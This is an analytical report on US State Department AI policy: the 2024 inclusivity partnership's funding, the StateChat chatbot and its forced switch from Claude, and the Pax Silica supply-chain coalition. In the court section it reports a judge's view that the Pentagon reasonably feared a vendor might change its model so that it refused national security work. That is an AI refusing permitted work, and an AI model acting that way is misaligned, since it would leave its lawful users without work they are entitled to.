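| Plus $33 million in planned government spending | $75 million |
| Plus IBM's $45 million | $120 million |
| Plus the rest of Google's funding | $505 million |
| Plus Microsoft's investment | $12.5 billion |

The total passes $100 million only on a generous count that includes either IBM's programme, which is mainly about environmental problems, or three more years of Nvidia's training. If the department meant to include Microsoft, the $100 million figure is far too low, because Microsoft's pledge alone is 120 times as large.

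Google's chief executive had already announced its $120 million fund at a UN summit before the partnership was announced, and Eastern Mirror's *Sundar Pichai announces $120 million ‘Global AI Opportunity Fund’* (2024) reported it on 22 September. *Google at the 79th United Nations General Assembly*, by Google's head of government affairs (Bhatia, 2024), described the other $275 million as "already committed" and did not mention the memorandum. It is unclear whether the $10 million came from the $120 million or the $275 million, because the fact sheet introduces it with the words "of this" straight after describing the $275 million. Either way, Google was probably earmarking money it had already promised.

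Microsoft's $12 billion was mostly business investment. The company builds data centres because it expects customers to pay to use them, and it has kept building them. In February 2026, Smith and Crampton's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* said Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to developing countries. iAfrica reported that the company had spent more than $8 billion the year before on data centres in regions including Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. This suggests that Microsoft largely did what it had said it would, and that it would have done so without the State Department.

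Progress still varied by country. In January 2026, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) noted, citing the news outlet Semafor, that construction had not begun on Microsoft's planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, which was due to open that May.

### The government's share

Blinken told the audience that the department and USAID "will spend" $33 million in foreign assistance on AI. In the fact sheet's more cautious wording, the department "intends" to provide $10 million for the partnership's objectives, subject to the availability of funds, and "plans" to provide another $23 million by working with Congress.

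Only the $10 million was specifically for the partnership. Its uses included access to compute credits, so some of it might have ended up with the companies that sell them. The $23 million was for AI programmes more broadly:

- more than $12 million for democracy, human and labour rights, and justice;
- about $5 million for educational and cultural exchanges;
- more than $3 million for detecting false information and preventing online hate from leading to violence against religious minorities;
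- $1.3 million for a USAID programme on responsible AI;
- $1.2 million for AI policy in the Americas.

About two-thirds of the $23 million would therefore have gone to work on rights, democracy and harmful content online. That work was unlikely to survive a change of administration, and the presidential election was six weeks away at the launch.

### The call for projects and the silence that followed

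In January 2025 the department invited expressions of interest from people with projects to propose. Its one-page flyer set a deadline of 31 January and carried the number of a department cable, which suggests that embassies were meant to pass it on. The flyer stated that the partners had "announced plans to provide" $100 million, a change from the earlier wording that they "commit" it.

Applicants could easily have misunderstood what the call offered. On 17 January Turkey's Council of Higher Education, YÖK (2025), advertised it and mentioned $10 million of State Department funding. But Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, written for a site about technology in development, inferred from the terms that the call was probably for Anthropic's $1 million. As Vota read them, the terms required a project to have at least one leader with a government affiliation and to need Claude accounts or credits. A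 university that answered YÖK's notice hoping for a research grant might therefore have been applying for access to Claude instead.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January, 11 days before the deadline, and his administration suspended foreign assistance worldwide that month. *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an article by a former department employee in the newsletter Not So Foreign Policy, says the suspension halted the department's work overnight and undid progress at the cyber bureau. Six months after the suspension, the reorganisation broke up the bureau, whose press office had been the contact for the partnership.

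Searches for the partnership's name on the web, in recent news and in research papers found no sign that the call led to an award or a selected project, and no closure notice. They did not cover USAspending, the federal database of awards, which could list a grant under another name. Donated credits might not appear there, because a company can give them to a foreign ministry without a federal award.

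In January 2026, Okolo wrote that the partnership had an "unclear status" and later in the same article called it "inoperational". The grant-search service Granted AI has a copy of the launch page in its listing *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)*. The copy carries the banner of the department's archive for 2021 to 2025, which the department no longer updates. The partnership most likely lapsed after the change of administration, as its memorandum was non-binding and nobody needed to cancel it.

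Money for new AI projects was also scarce. Devex's *Billions of dollars in US aid trickle in from State* reported that the department obligated $4.7 billion in new foreign aid in the second half of 2025, about a fifth of what it and USAID had spent in comparable periods. Health and humanitarian relief remained the priorities.

### Aid, publicity or market-building?

The companies mostly gave public-spirited reasons for joining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted AI's benefits to reach people wherever they lived and whatever language they spoke. James Manyika of Google, who grew up in a developing country, warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. David Zapolsky of Amazon pointed to Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit in Kenya that uses AI to answer mothers' questions by text message and refer urgent cases. He said it reached 1.5 million mothers.

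The companies had commercial reasons too. A developer who learns to build on free Amazon credits may well stay with Amazon when the credits run out, because moving to a rival takes time and money. Meta offered training in its open-source models, and Anthropic's representative, Sarah Heck, invited governments of any size to get in touch when she spoke on stage. Okolo observed that companies' projects in developing countries often follow business needs, such as entering a market, and that companies can withdraw if their strategy or profits change.

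In *AI utopian propaganda reaches fever pitch* (Bicheno, 2024), the editorial director of the trade site Telecoms.com criticized the partnership, writing sarcastically that any new markets for the companies or growth in American influence would be "purely coincidental". He noted that $100 million was a small fraction of the partners' resources.

Supporters did not really deny the commercial motive. Blinken said that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity" and would serve American companies and investors as well as the national interest. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, praised the launch as "a new form of public-private partnership" that focused on what AI development most needs. *An Open Door*, a Meta-funded paper from the think tank CSIS, makes a similar case for sharing American companies' expertise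 with developing countries. But it also warns that countries unable to adapt AI to their own needs risk "a new cycle of digital colonialism".

The criticism that the partnership builds markets for the companies is largely right, but that alone does not make it a bad idea. A clinic can benefit from credits that also win Amazon a customer. The clinic will have a problem, though, if the credits run out and it cannot afford either the full price or a move to another supplier. The launch announcements did not address this risk.

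The charge that the partnership was publicity is harder to answer. The department let companies repeat publicly promises they had already made, and there is no public record of what the new promises achieved. The organisers had only four months before the administration changed, but they took more than three of those months to get to a call for projects.

### What took its place

The department still funds AI projects abroad, but with a more openly commercial purpose. In 2026 its cyber bureau advertised a $4 million award in *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* for a recipient that would help foreign governments write AI strategies and remove regulatory barriers to investment. The recipient could also train officials and give them cloud credits, much as the 2024 partnership had promised, but the goal is now for those countries to "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies".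 The bureau will track the number and value of the resulting deals, and how many involve a US company.

The new award is small but has firmer terms than the old memorandum. It is a cooperative agreement lasting up to three years, and the recipient must report every quarter. The money comes from the 2024 appropriation, so at least some of the aid Congress approved for the year the partnership launched was still available for AI work two years later.

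Much larger sums are going to specific products. MeriTalk's *State Dept Advances Full Stack AI Exports With 200M Indo Pacific Fund* reported that the department was offering $200 million in foreign assistance to expand access to cheap smartphones with AI features. In November 2025 the department also promised up to $150 million to Zipline, a California company that delivers medical supplies using AI. Okolo explained that the payments depend on African governments signing $400 million in contracts, which protects American taxpayers, but doubted that heavily indebted countries could afford to sign.

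Okolo would prefer local research and training to have steady funding from one administration to the next. The European Union has allocated €500.5 million to research partnerships with African institutions, many times the $33 million that Blinken announced.

Some of the same companies have since pursued the "context" aim elsewhere. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in languages for which little data exists. Pollard reported that the coalition hopes to reach more than 3 billion people over five years. Its governance was unsettled at launch, but a secretariat will track each member's promises, and the foundation may press members to fill the larger gaps. The State Department announced no comparable tracking for its own partnership.

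## StateChat: the department as a customer of AI companies

The State Department also buys AI for its own staff. Its main tool is StateChat, an internal chatbot that employees use for research, drafting and translation. In March 2026, the department switched StateChat from Anthropic's model to another company's at a few days' notice, after the president ordered the government to stop using Anthropic.

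### How the tool works

Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, an account by the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for StateChat. Cables are the formal written reports that embassies and Washington send each other. The department wanted a tool that would speed up the reading and writing that cables require.

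The Center for Analytics, a data and AI team in the department's technology bureau, built StateChat and launched it in 2024. The team built a secure platform around models that companies had already trained, rather than training its own. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that the chatbot used technology from Palantir and Microsoft. The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, counts four major AI laboratories among the project's outside partners.

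StateChat can add material from the department's own files to an employee's question before sending it to the model. It sends the text through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to use another, and receives the answer the same way. All this happens inside a closed environment that the department controls. Because the chatbot and the model are separate programs, engineers can connect StateChat to a different company's model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

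Employees may enter sensitive but unclassified information, such as personnel records or much of what foreign officials tell diplomats in private, but not classified material. To allow this, the team needed a "High" security authorisation, the strictest of three levels for unclassified federal systems, which took about a year to get. With a lower authorisation, the chatbot would have been far less useful because employees could not have used it on cables or internal reports.

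Testing began with about 150 people. The early version allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process a document. Testers soon said they needed document uploads and connections to the department's data. The test group grew to 8,000 in five months. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports 23,000 users by the end of the first quarter after launch and more than 62,000 by June 2026.

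Most uses of StateChat are routine, such as translating a document, drafting a report or checking what the department's internal manual requires. Other uses could affect people's careers. In June 2025 the department announced that staff would use StateChat to help choose members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, the panels that decide on promotions. The chatbot would not choose whom to promote, but an officer who missed a promotion might still want to know how it helped choose the panel.

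The same platform supports other software. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* described test areas where technical staff and other employees can try their own ideas with approved models. According to the playbook, employees have used the platform for more than 120 projects, including tools for managing life-threatening crises.

### A quicker source of money

The department paid for part of this work with $18.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). Congress created the fund in 2017 to pay for government technology projects, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs it.

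A normal budget request would have been too slow. Agencies send their requests to the White House about a year before the fiscal year starts, and Congress then has to pass the budget, often late. The TMF investment began in May 2024. To get money for that fiscal year through the normal process, the department would have had to request it around September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out.

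The fund's board can approve a project at any time of year. It releases the money in stages as the work progresses, and the agency may have to repay some or all of it. The department used its award for secure infrastructure, specialist staff, training and rules on how employees may use the tools. Such an award mainly helps an agency build something, so the department still has to find money for later running costs, including whatever it pays for the models.

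The fund also depends on Congress. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported that the fund's acting director wanted to start new projects before a funding deadline on 11 December 2026, after which the fund would be unable to start any more.

### What the savings figures measure

The TMF account gives several results for StateChat. They measure different things, and some agree only under assumptions that the account does not state. The table converts each result into a figure that is easier to compare, using 52 weeks a year.

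| Claimed result | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| 62,000 employees reached | About 78% of a workforce of 80,000 |
| 98% adoption "across global posts" | The share of embassies and other posts with users, not the share of employees |
| 2 hours saved per user each week | 124,000 hours a week, or 6.4 million a year, if it applies to all 62,000 |
| 20,000 hours saved each week across top uses | About 1 million hours a year, or 19 minutes a week per user |
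| Nearly 2 million hours saved in 2026 | About 38,000 hours a week, or 37 minutes a week per user |
| Savings worth $94 million | About $47 an hour |

MeriTalk's wording makes clear that the 98% refers to diplomatic posts. It is the easiest figure to misread because the account places it directly after the number of employees. An embassy with 400 staff could presumably count as having adopted StateChat even if only a few of them used it.

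The figures for hours saved are harder to reconcile, because if all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, the yearly total would be more than three times the forecast for 2026. The figures fit if only about 19,000 people, less than a third of users, save two hours a week and the others save nothing. The top uses would then account for roughly half of the total. This pattern is plausible for office software, since many people try a new tool and fewer rely on it, but it would mean that the two-hour average describes regular users, not all 62,000.

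The department collected at least some of its evidence through a survey in August and September 2025. About 3,700 employees started it and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse, equal to about 4% of the number of users the following June. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time. The average saving was 1.6 hours a week *per task*, so someone who used StateChat for two tasks could report more than three hours. The survey also found that 96% would recommend the tool. The TMF account gives the same percentage, so its two-hour average probably comes from the same survey.

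Employees chose whether to take part in the survey, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. They also estimated their own time savings, which is difficult even for someone with no opinion of the product. Smith reported that the department itself cautioned against statistical inference from the results, which means the answers should not be used to calculate savings for the whole workforce. The forecast of nearly 2 million hours must rest on such a calculation, unless the department also had usage records that allowed a better estimate.

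The $94 million is the value of staff time, not money the department can spend elsewhere. Even so, the investment may well have been worthwhile. If the true saving were only a fifth of the forecast, one year's saving would be worth slightly more than the $18.2 million award, though that comparison leaves out running costs and any money the department added.

Training has not quite kept up with use. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page for a sponsored webcast, says the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI. Even if all of them use StateChat, about 7,000 users would still be untrained.

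### The switch from Claude to GPT-4.1

By early 2026 StateChat ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its products. The company wanted safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump called this an attempt to "strong-arm" the government, and on 27 February he ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

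Trump gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, but the State Department took only a few days. *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, describes an internal memo in which the department told staff that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now".

Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reported, based on another internal document, that the department asked employees who had set up custom assistants on Claude to switch to another approved model by 6 March, one week after the president's order. According to a source familiar with the system, Claude's training data extended to June 2025, while that of its replacement, GPT-4.1, stopped at May 2024.

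Thirteen months is a long gap for a foreign ministry. Training data that ended in May 2024 would not include Trump's win in the November election, Marco Rubio's appointment as Secretary of State or the department's takeover of much of USAID's work. StateChat can partly make up for this by giving the model recent cables and reports. But an employee who asks a general question without attaching a document could get an outdated answer that sounds entirely confident.

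### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March. The case in California challenged both the government-wide ban and the Pentagon's label, so its outcome mattered directly to the State Department. The case in Washington, D.C. challenged a parallel label the Pentagon had issued under a different law.

On 26 March Rita Lin, the federal district judge hearing the California case, temporarily blocked the president's order. The law-firm alert *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists the State Department among the agencies that had to comply. Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) allowed agencies to take any lawful action available to them before the ban. The State Department could therefore keep OpenAI's model if it preferred it, but could no longer exclude Claude because of the president's order.

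The ruling came less than four weeks after the ban. If the department had used more of its six months, it might never have needed to switch. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) reports that the government told the court on 6 April that it had restored access to Anthropic's products across its systems and contracts. The GSA also returned the company to the schedule from which agencies buy.

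In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company proper notice and failed to follow required procedures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic lost its argument about the separation of powers and its claims against some agencies that had not acted on the ban or had done so only temporarily. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* described the order against enforcing the ban as permanent.

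The Pentagon won the Washington case on 25 September by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. The ruling does not revive the ban on other agencies.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still listed as open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government has appealed the California ruling, and that appeal was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). For now, the State Department may use Claude but does not have to.

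It is unclear which model StateChat runs today. Searches of the web and recent news found no announcement of a return to Claude or of a successor to GPT-4.1. The government's statement to the court in April covered agencies in general, so the department may have made Claude available again on its platform while leaving StateChat on an OpenAI model.

### What it takes to replace a supplier

StateChat kept working after staff lost access to Claude. An agency that had bought a finished product built solely on Claude would have had to replace it, and security authorisation for the new product might have taken another year.

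But a replacement can be no better than the models an agency has already approved. By March 2026 OpenAI had released newer models than GPT-4.1. The department probably chose GPT-4.1 because it had already cleared that model for sensitive information, though it did not explain the choice. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money even when nobody uses its model. Engineers have to update the spare model and test it on the department's own work, because two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions. Independent testers examined StateChat for ten categories of risk before its launch, and repeating that properly in a few days would be hard.

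Even with a new model, StateChat may still rely on Palantir and Microsoft for parts of the platform itself. If it does, replacing either company would probably be harder than replacing Anthropic was. Price may also become a problem. Agencies first got Claude through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates favourable software prices for the government, and Nextgov/FCW noted that many of those prices were temporary.

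The two courts disagreed about how much a customer should worry about its supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would refuse national security work. According to Mayrell's account of her March opinion, Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic could disable its software once the government had installed it on national security systems. In August she added that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage.

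Katsas's concern is somewhat reasonable for any customer, because an AI company decides how each new version of its model behaves. But OpenAI and Google have the same control over their models. A government worried about this would do better to test each version before installing it and keep an alternative ready than to ban one company after a public argument.

The government's contract terms may also reduce the number of alternative models available to the State Department. In April the GSA was moving towards a standard clause that would require AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their products. A company that restricts some lawful uses would have to drop those restrictions or stop selling under those contracts. The department has already had to change its chatbot because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which it had no evident part.

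### The July 2026 playbook

In July 2026 the department published its playbook for agencies that want to build similar tools. The playbook's main technical advice is to create a shared platform that can hold several products, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). The Energy Department has similarly placed its chatbot on a wider AI platform called Joulix.

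The playbook also gives a realistic idea of how long the work takes. It divides a project into seven phases:

- two to three years of groundwork on data, strategy and staff;
- four to six months for a first prototype;
- four to six months of wider testing;
- four to six weeks for the launch;
- six to eight months to encourage use;
- four to six months to add more complex functions;
- six to eight weeks to assess the results.

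Completing these steps one after another would take an agency about 3.75 to 5.5 years, with more than half of that time passing before anyone builds a prototype. The TMF could give the State Department money quickly, but the department had already opened its Center for Analytics in 2019 and written its first data strategy in 2021. Without such preparation, an agency that received the same award would probably move much more slowly.

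The department also had experience with smaller AI projects. In one, staff used AI to digitise and translate more than 115,000 documents and extract financial data from them. According to the playbook, this saved 76,500 hours and avoided $6 million in costs. A defined task like this is easier to evaluate than a general chatbot because an agency can estimate what processing the same documents by hand would have cost.

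### From answering questions to taking actions

The department now wants AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* gives an example from the department's chief information officer. An employee who asks an agent how much leave they have left should also be able to have it submit a leave request, even though requests are handled in a different computer system.

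The TMF is providing another $17.3 million for this project, which began in July 2026. Will reported in October that the department had already received more than half of the money. The department plans to use agents to handle help-desk requests and assist with research and scenario planning. Employees will also be able to build their own agents.

The fund forecasts that the finished system will save policy teams and the help desk over 100,000 working hours a year. It values the time savings at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because $20 million divided by 100,000 hours is $200 an hour, more than four times the rate implied by the StateChat figures. At the StateChat rate, 100,000 hours would be worth $4.7 million a year, and the project would take almost four years to recover its cost instead of a little over one. The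 number of hours saved may be far above 100,000, or the dollar figure may include time saved by other employees.

The main safeguard is that a person will review "every automated decision". The department has also promised to follow minimum risk management practices, the checks White House rules require for AI with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Human review should work well for a leave request, where the employee can see at once whether the dates are right. Checking a research summary is harder, because the reviewer may have to read the original documents to notice that the agent omitted something important.

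Time spent checking StateChat's answers also reduces the savings. In the 2025 survey, some regular users said the tool had saved them no time, and they gave the effort of checking as one reason.

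## Pax Silica: a coalition of governments built around companies

The department could replace StateChat's model within days because it had another American supplier. Most of the AI supply chain, which runs from minerals and chip factories to data centres and models, is harder to replace, and China dominates several of its early stages. In December 2025 the department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that want to rely less on China for these supplies.

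The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound manufacturers use to make silicon for chips. Asia Times noted that the department's fact sheet invokes the Pax Romana and the Pax Americana.

Only governments and the European Union sign Pax Silica's declarations, but Under Secretary Jacob Helberg, who designed the coalition, expects companies to do most of the work. In a January 2026 talk, recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he called the private sector "our biggest weapon" and said it was "in the driver's seat". Governments would remove regulatory hurdles, protect intellectual property and create incentives, while companies would run the projects.

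### What the founding declaration asks for

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The full text appears in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The signatories encourage partnerships at every level of the supply chain, from software and frontier models to mineral refining and energy. They want to "mobilize" companies from their own economies and promote a trusted group of AI developers and vendors. They also plan to cooperate on investment security, which usually means checking who is buying stakes in sensitive firms and infrastructure.

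Much of the declaration is about unfair competition, including dumping, which means selling goods abroad at artificially low prices. Suppose an Australian company opens a refinery for a mineral used in chips, and a state-backed Chinese rival cuts its prices until the refinery closes. Australia could put a tariff on the Chinese product, but that would do little if the refinery's main customers were in Japan and South Korea. Several governments would have to act together, which is a good reason to have a coalition.

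The declaration does not oblige them to do so. The signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and will take joint action only "as appropriate". The text contains no budget, deadline or secretariat, and no procedure for dealing with a government that ignores it. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration "a non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

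Helberg has described it in stronger terms. Asia Times quoted him as saying it "commits us to a process" of aligning export controls and foreign investment screening. The declaration never uses the words "export controls", and its reference to the signatories' "respective policies" leaves each government free to keep its own. At the Hudson Institute, Helberg also mentioned "dependency caps", which are not in the declaration. These are presumably limits on how much of a product may come from one country, and members would lower them over time.

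Pax Silica's most attractive promise is that signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) went further, reporting that members gain preferred access to advanced chips and frontier AI systems. The State Department cannot guarantee this access because it doesn't control the export licences or the models.

### Why membership began with countries that host key companies

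Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that Pax Silica brought together the countries whose companies could discuss raising production or securing minerals. South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's advanced memory chips. Japan has suppliers of the chemicals and optical equipment that chip factories need. A foreign ministry cannot order these companies to expand, but it can offer them permits, subsidies or protection from dumping.

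Helberg thought the group accounted for about 76% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. He was probably including Taiwan, because the nine governments that had signed by then would fall well short of that figure on their own. Taiwan has not signed the declaration, though it took part in the December summit and issued a joint statement with the United States on the declaration and economic security in January 2026. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes Taiwan as perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and semiconductors, and notes that US officials have hinted it may sign later.

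Some early members mainly offered money and energy rather than chip companies. Gulf News explained that large data centres need stable power and long-term financing, and that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can supply both. Australia has critical minerals.

India had a different reason to join. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed it in a middle tier of countries whose access to advanced chips depended on licences. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. As Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained, Pax Silica instead offered India access to American technology as a trusted partner. India signed in February, while it was hosting an international AI summit.

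By June 2026, the coalition was recruiting countries that controlled any important part of the supply chain, whether or not they had a leading technology company. Of the members that joined that month, the Netherlands clearly fit the original idea of a coalition built around companies, because it is home to ASML, the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips. But Kazakhstan's main contribution is minerals, and Panama's is a shipping route.

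### Counting the members

The table gives the most likely sequence. It counts the EU as one member.

| Date | New signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 12 and 15 January 2026 | Qatar, then the UAE | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
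| Around 25 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama | 23 |
| By August 2026 | Probably two more | 25 |

Published totals for Pax Silica's membership in June range from 21 to 24, partly because Greece can be counted twice. Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* listed it among 15 members before the summit, but Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau announced it as one of nine new signatories, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Adding nine to 15 gives 24, while counting Greece only once gives 23.

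Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported Helberg's total as 22, possibly because he left out the EU, which is not a country, or the United States. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists 21 members, omitting Chile and Panama, but gives the total as 24 in a photo caption. The caption may be right, since MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the department named ten new signatories that week, one more than Landau did. The tenth could be Italy, which Helberg had suggested would join soon.

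The count of 25 comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the technology policy think tank ITIF. ITIF distinguishes it from the figure of 35 often reported in the news, which is the number of countries that signed a broader statement on AI in June. Bahrain, for example, signed that statement without joining Pax Silica.

### What companies have agreed to

Companies take part in Pax Silica through events, investment groups and side agreements. The named participants have promised little that an outsider could check.

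| Participant | Occasion | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala | Investor Consortium, March 2026 | To review possible projects and coordinate investments, voluntarily |
| G42, Core42 and MGX | June 2026 summit | Nothing reported beyond attending; G42 had separately proposed a way to track chips |
| Stanford University | Foundry School, June 2026 | To develop seminars and a curriculum, under a memorandum of understanding |

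**The Investor Consortium** has the most money behind it. Helberg announced it in March 2026 at the Hill and Valley Forum, a network of technologists, investors and politicians he had founded. Its first members were SoftBank, a Japanese investment company; Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investor; and Mubadala, a state investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Zawya's *GCC wealth funds, SoftBank and Temasek part of US investment consortium* also lists Qatar's wealth fund.

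According to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), Helberg said the group would bring together as much as $1 trillion in assets under management. That figure covers everything the investors already manage, including shares, property and companies unrelated to AI. Investing 1% of $1 trillion in Pax Silica projects would amount to $10 billion, but the investors have not publicly promised even that much. EnterpriseAM reported that Mubadala's contribution was undisclosed and that members would review a list of projects and coordinate their decisions.

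*Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors*, a Tom's Hardware article citing The New York Times, gives an even larger figure of $4 trillion, which is a target for a voluntary consortium. The US government planned to contribute $250 million, a very small share of either total.

Helberg wants the consortium to invest in ways that are "commercially viable" and also serve a supply chain strategy. These aims can conflict, because a coalition adds most when a project is important for security but too risky or unprofitable to attract private investors. The consortium's members can turn such a project down unless a government covers part of the loss or guarantees a price. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that the coalition needs a few early wins and must still finalise its partnerships with companies before other countries will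 believe in them.

Jewish Insider reported that AI companies, investors and executives joined officials from at least two dozen countries at the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026 to look for deals. The UAE's delegation included the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the AI investor MGX, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

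American officials worry that advanced chips sold to the Gulf could end up serving China. In February G42 used Pax Silica to promote a system that would continuously record where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Inspectors would no longer have to rely on periodic audits, and other Pax Silica members could copy the system. G42 would benefit because it needs American approval to get the chips. But the system is built on G42's own technology, so its value would depend on whether outsiders could verify the records.

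**The Foundry School** will train people in advanced manufacturing. Helberg signed a memorandum with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, to develop seminars and a curriculum that institutions in member countries can teach. Helberg argued that few subjects mattered more to national power than advanced manufacturing, although universities had barely established it as a field of study. He had earlier advised a Stanford programme on geopolitics and technology. The department probably does not have to report the memorandum to Congress, because both parties are American.

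The role of companies at the coalition's November 2026 retreat in San Francisco is less clear. Coverage focused on the governments and their new declaration, and reported no company commitments. Some AI firms may well have attended, since many of the largest are nearby.

No American frontier AI company is among the named participants in the consortium or the Foundry School. Helberg cited Apple, but its chief executive had announced the company's plans for a secure chip supply chain at the White House in August 2025, four months before Pax Silica existed.

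### Three declarations, none of them binding

Pax Silica has produced three main texts, with different signatories.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | Declaration on AI Opportunity | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 December 2025 | 25 June 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35 countries | 10 governments |
| Main subject | Supply chains | AI policy and investment | Protecting technology and infrastructure |
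| Companies' role | Supply industrial strength and capital | Benefit from light regulation, venture capital and joint exports | Mostly indirect, as owners of what governments want to protect |
| New machinery | None | None reported | Five proposed working groups |
| What is binding | Nothing | Nothing | Apparently nothing; governments rely on their own laws |

The Declaration on AI Opportunity is the broadest. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives its official title as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, and some news reports call it the AI Opportunity Statement. Its signatories express a "desire" to pursue an approach to AI that favours entrepreneurship and innovation. Middle East AI News reported that they also agreed to cooperate on chips and energy research, make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, and explore exporting packages of AI technology together.

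Helberg explained the purpose more directly at the June summit, where he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". American AI companies would face fewer foreign rules if signatories followed this advice. But the statement does not require any country to repeal a law, and a government could plausibly call almost any AI law "pro-innovation".

The San Francisco Declaration has fewer signatories and a narrower aim. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were the first ten governments to join Pax Silica, which explains why the department called the event a "Founders Retreat".

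The ten governments agreed on how to identify two kinds of assets they want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes both, based on the State Department's press release. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile government a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

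Helberg had argued in January that members needed such definitions because countries integrating their supply chains should not discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. The November text gives members shared terms, but the categories are so broad that governments could still disagree about a particular port or chip. The Netherlands did not sign, so the agreement on sensitive technology does not include the government that licenses ASML's exports.

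The declaration proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation along the AI supply chain;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI itself.

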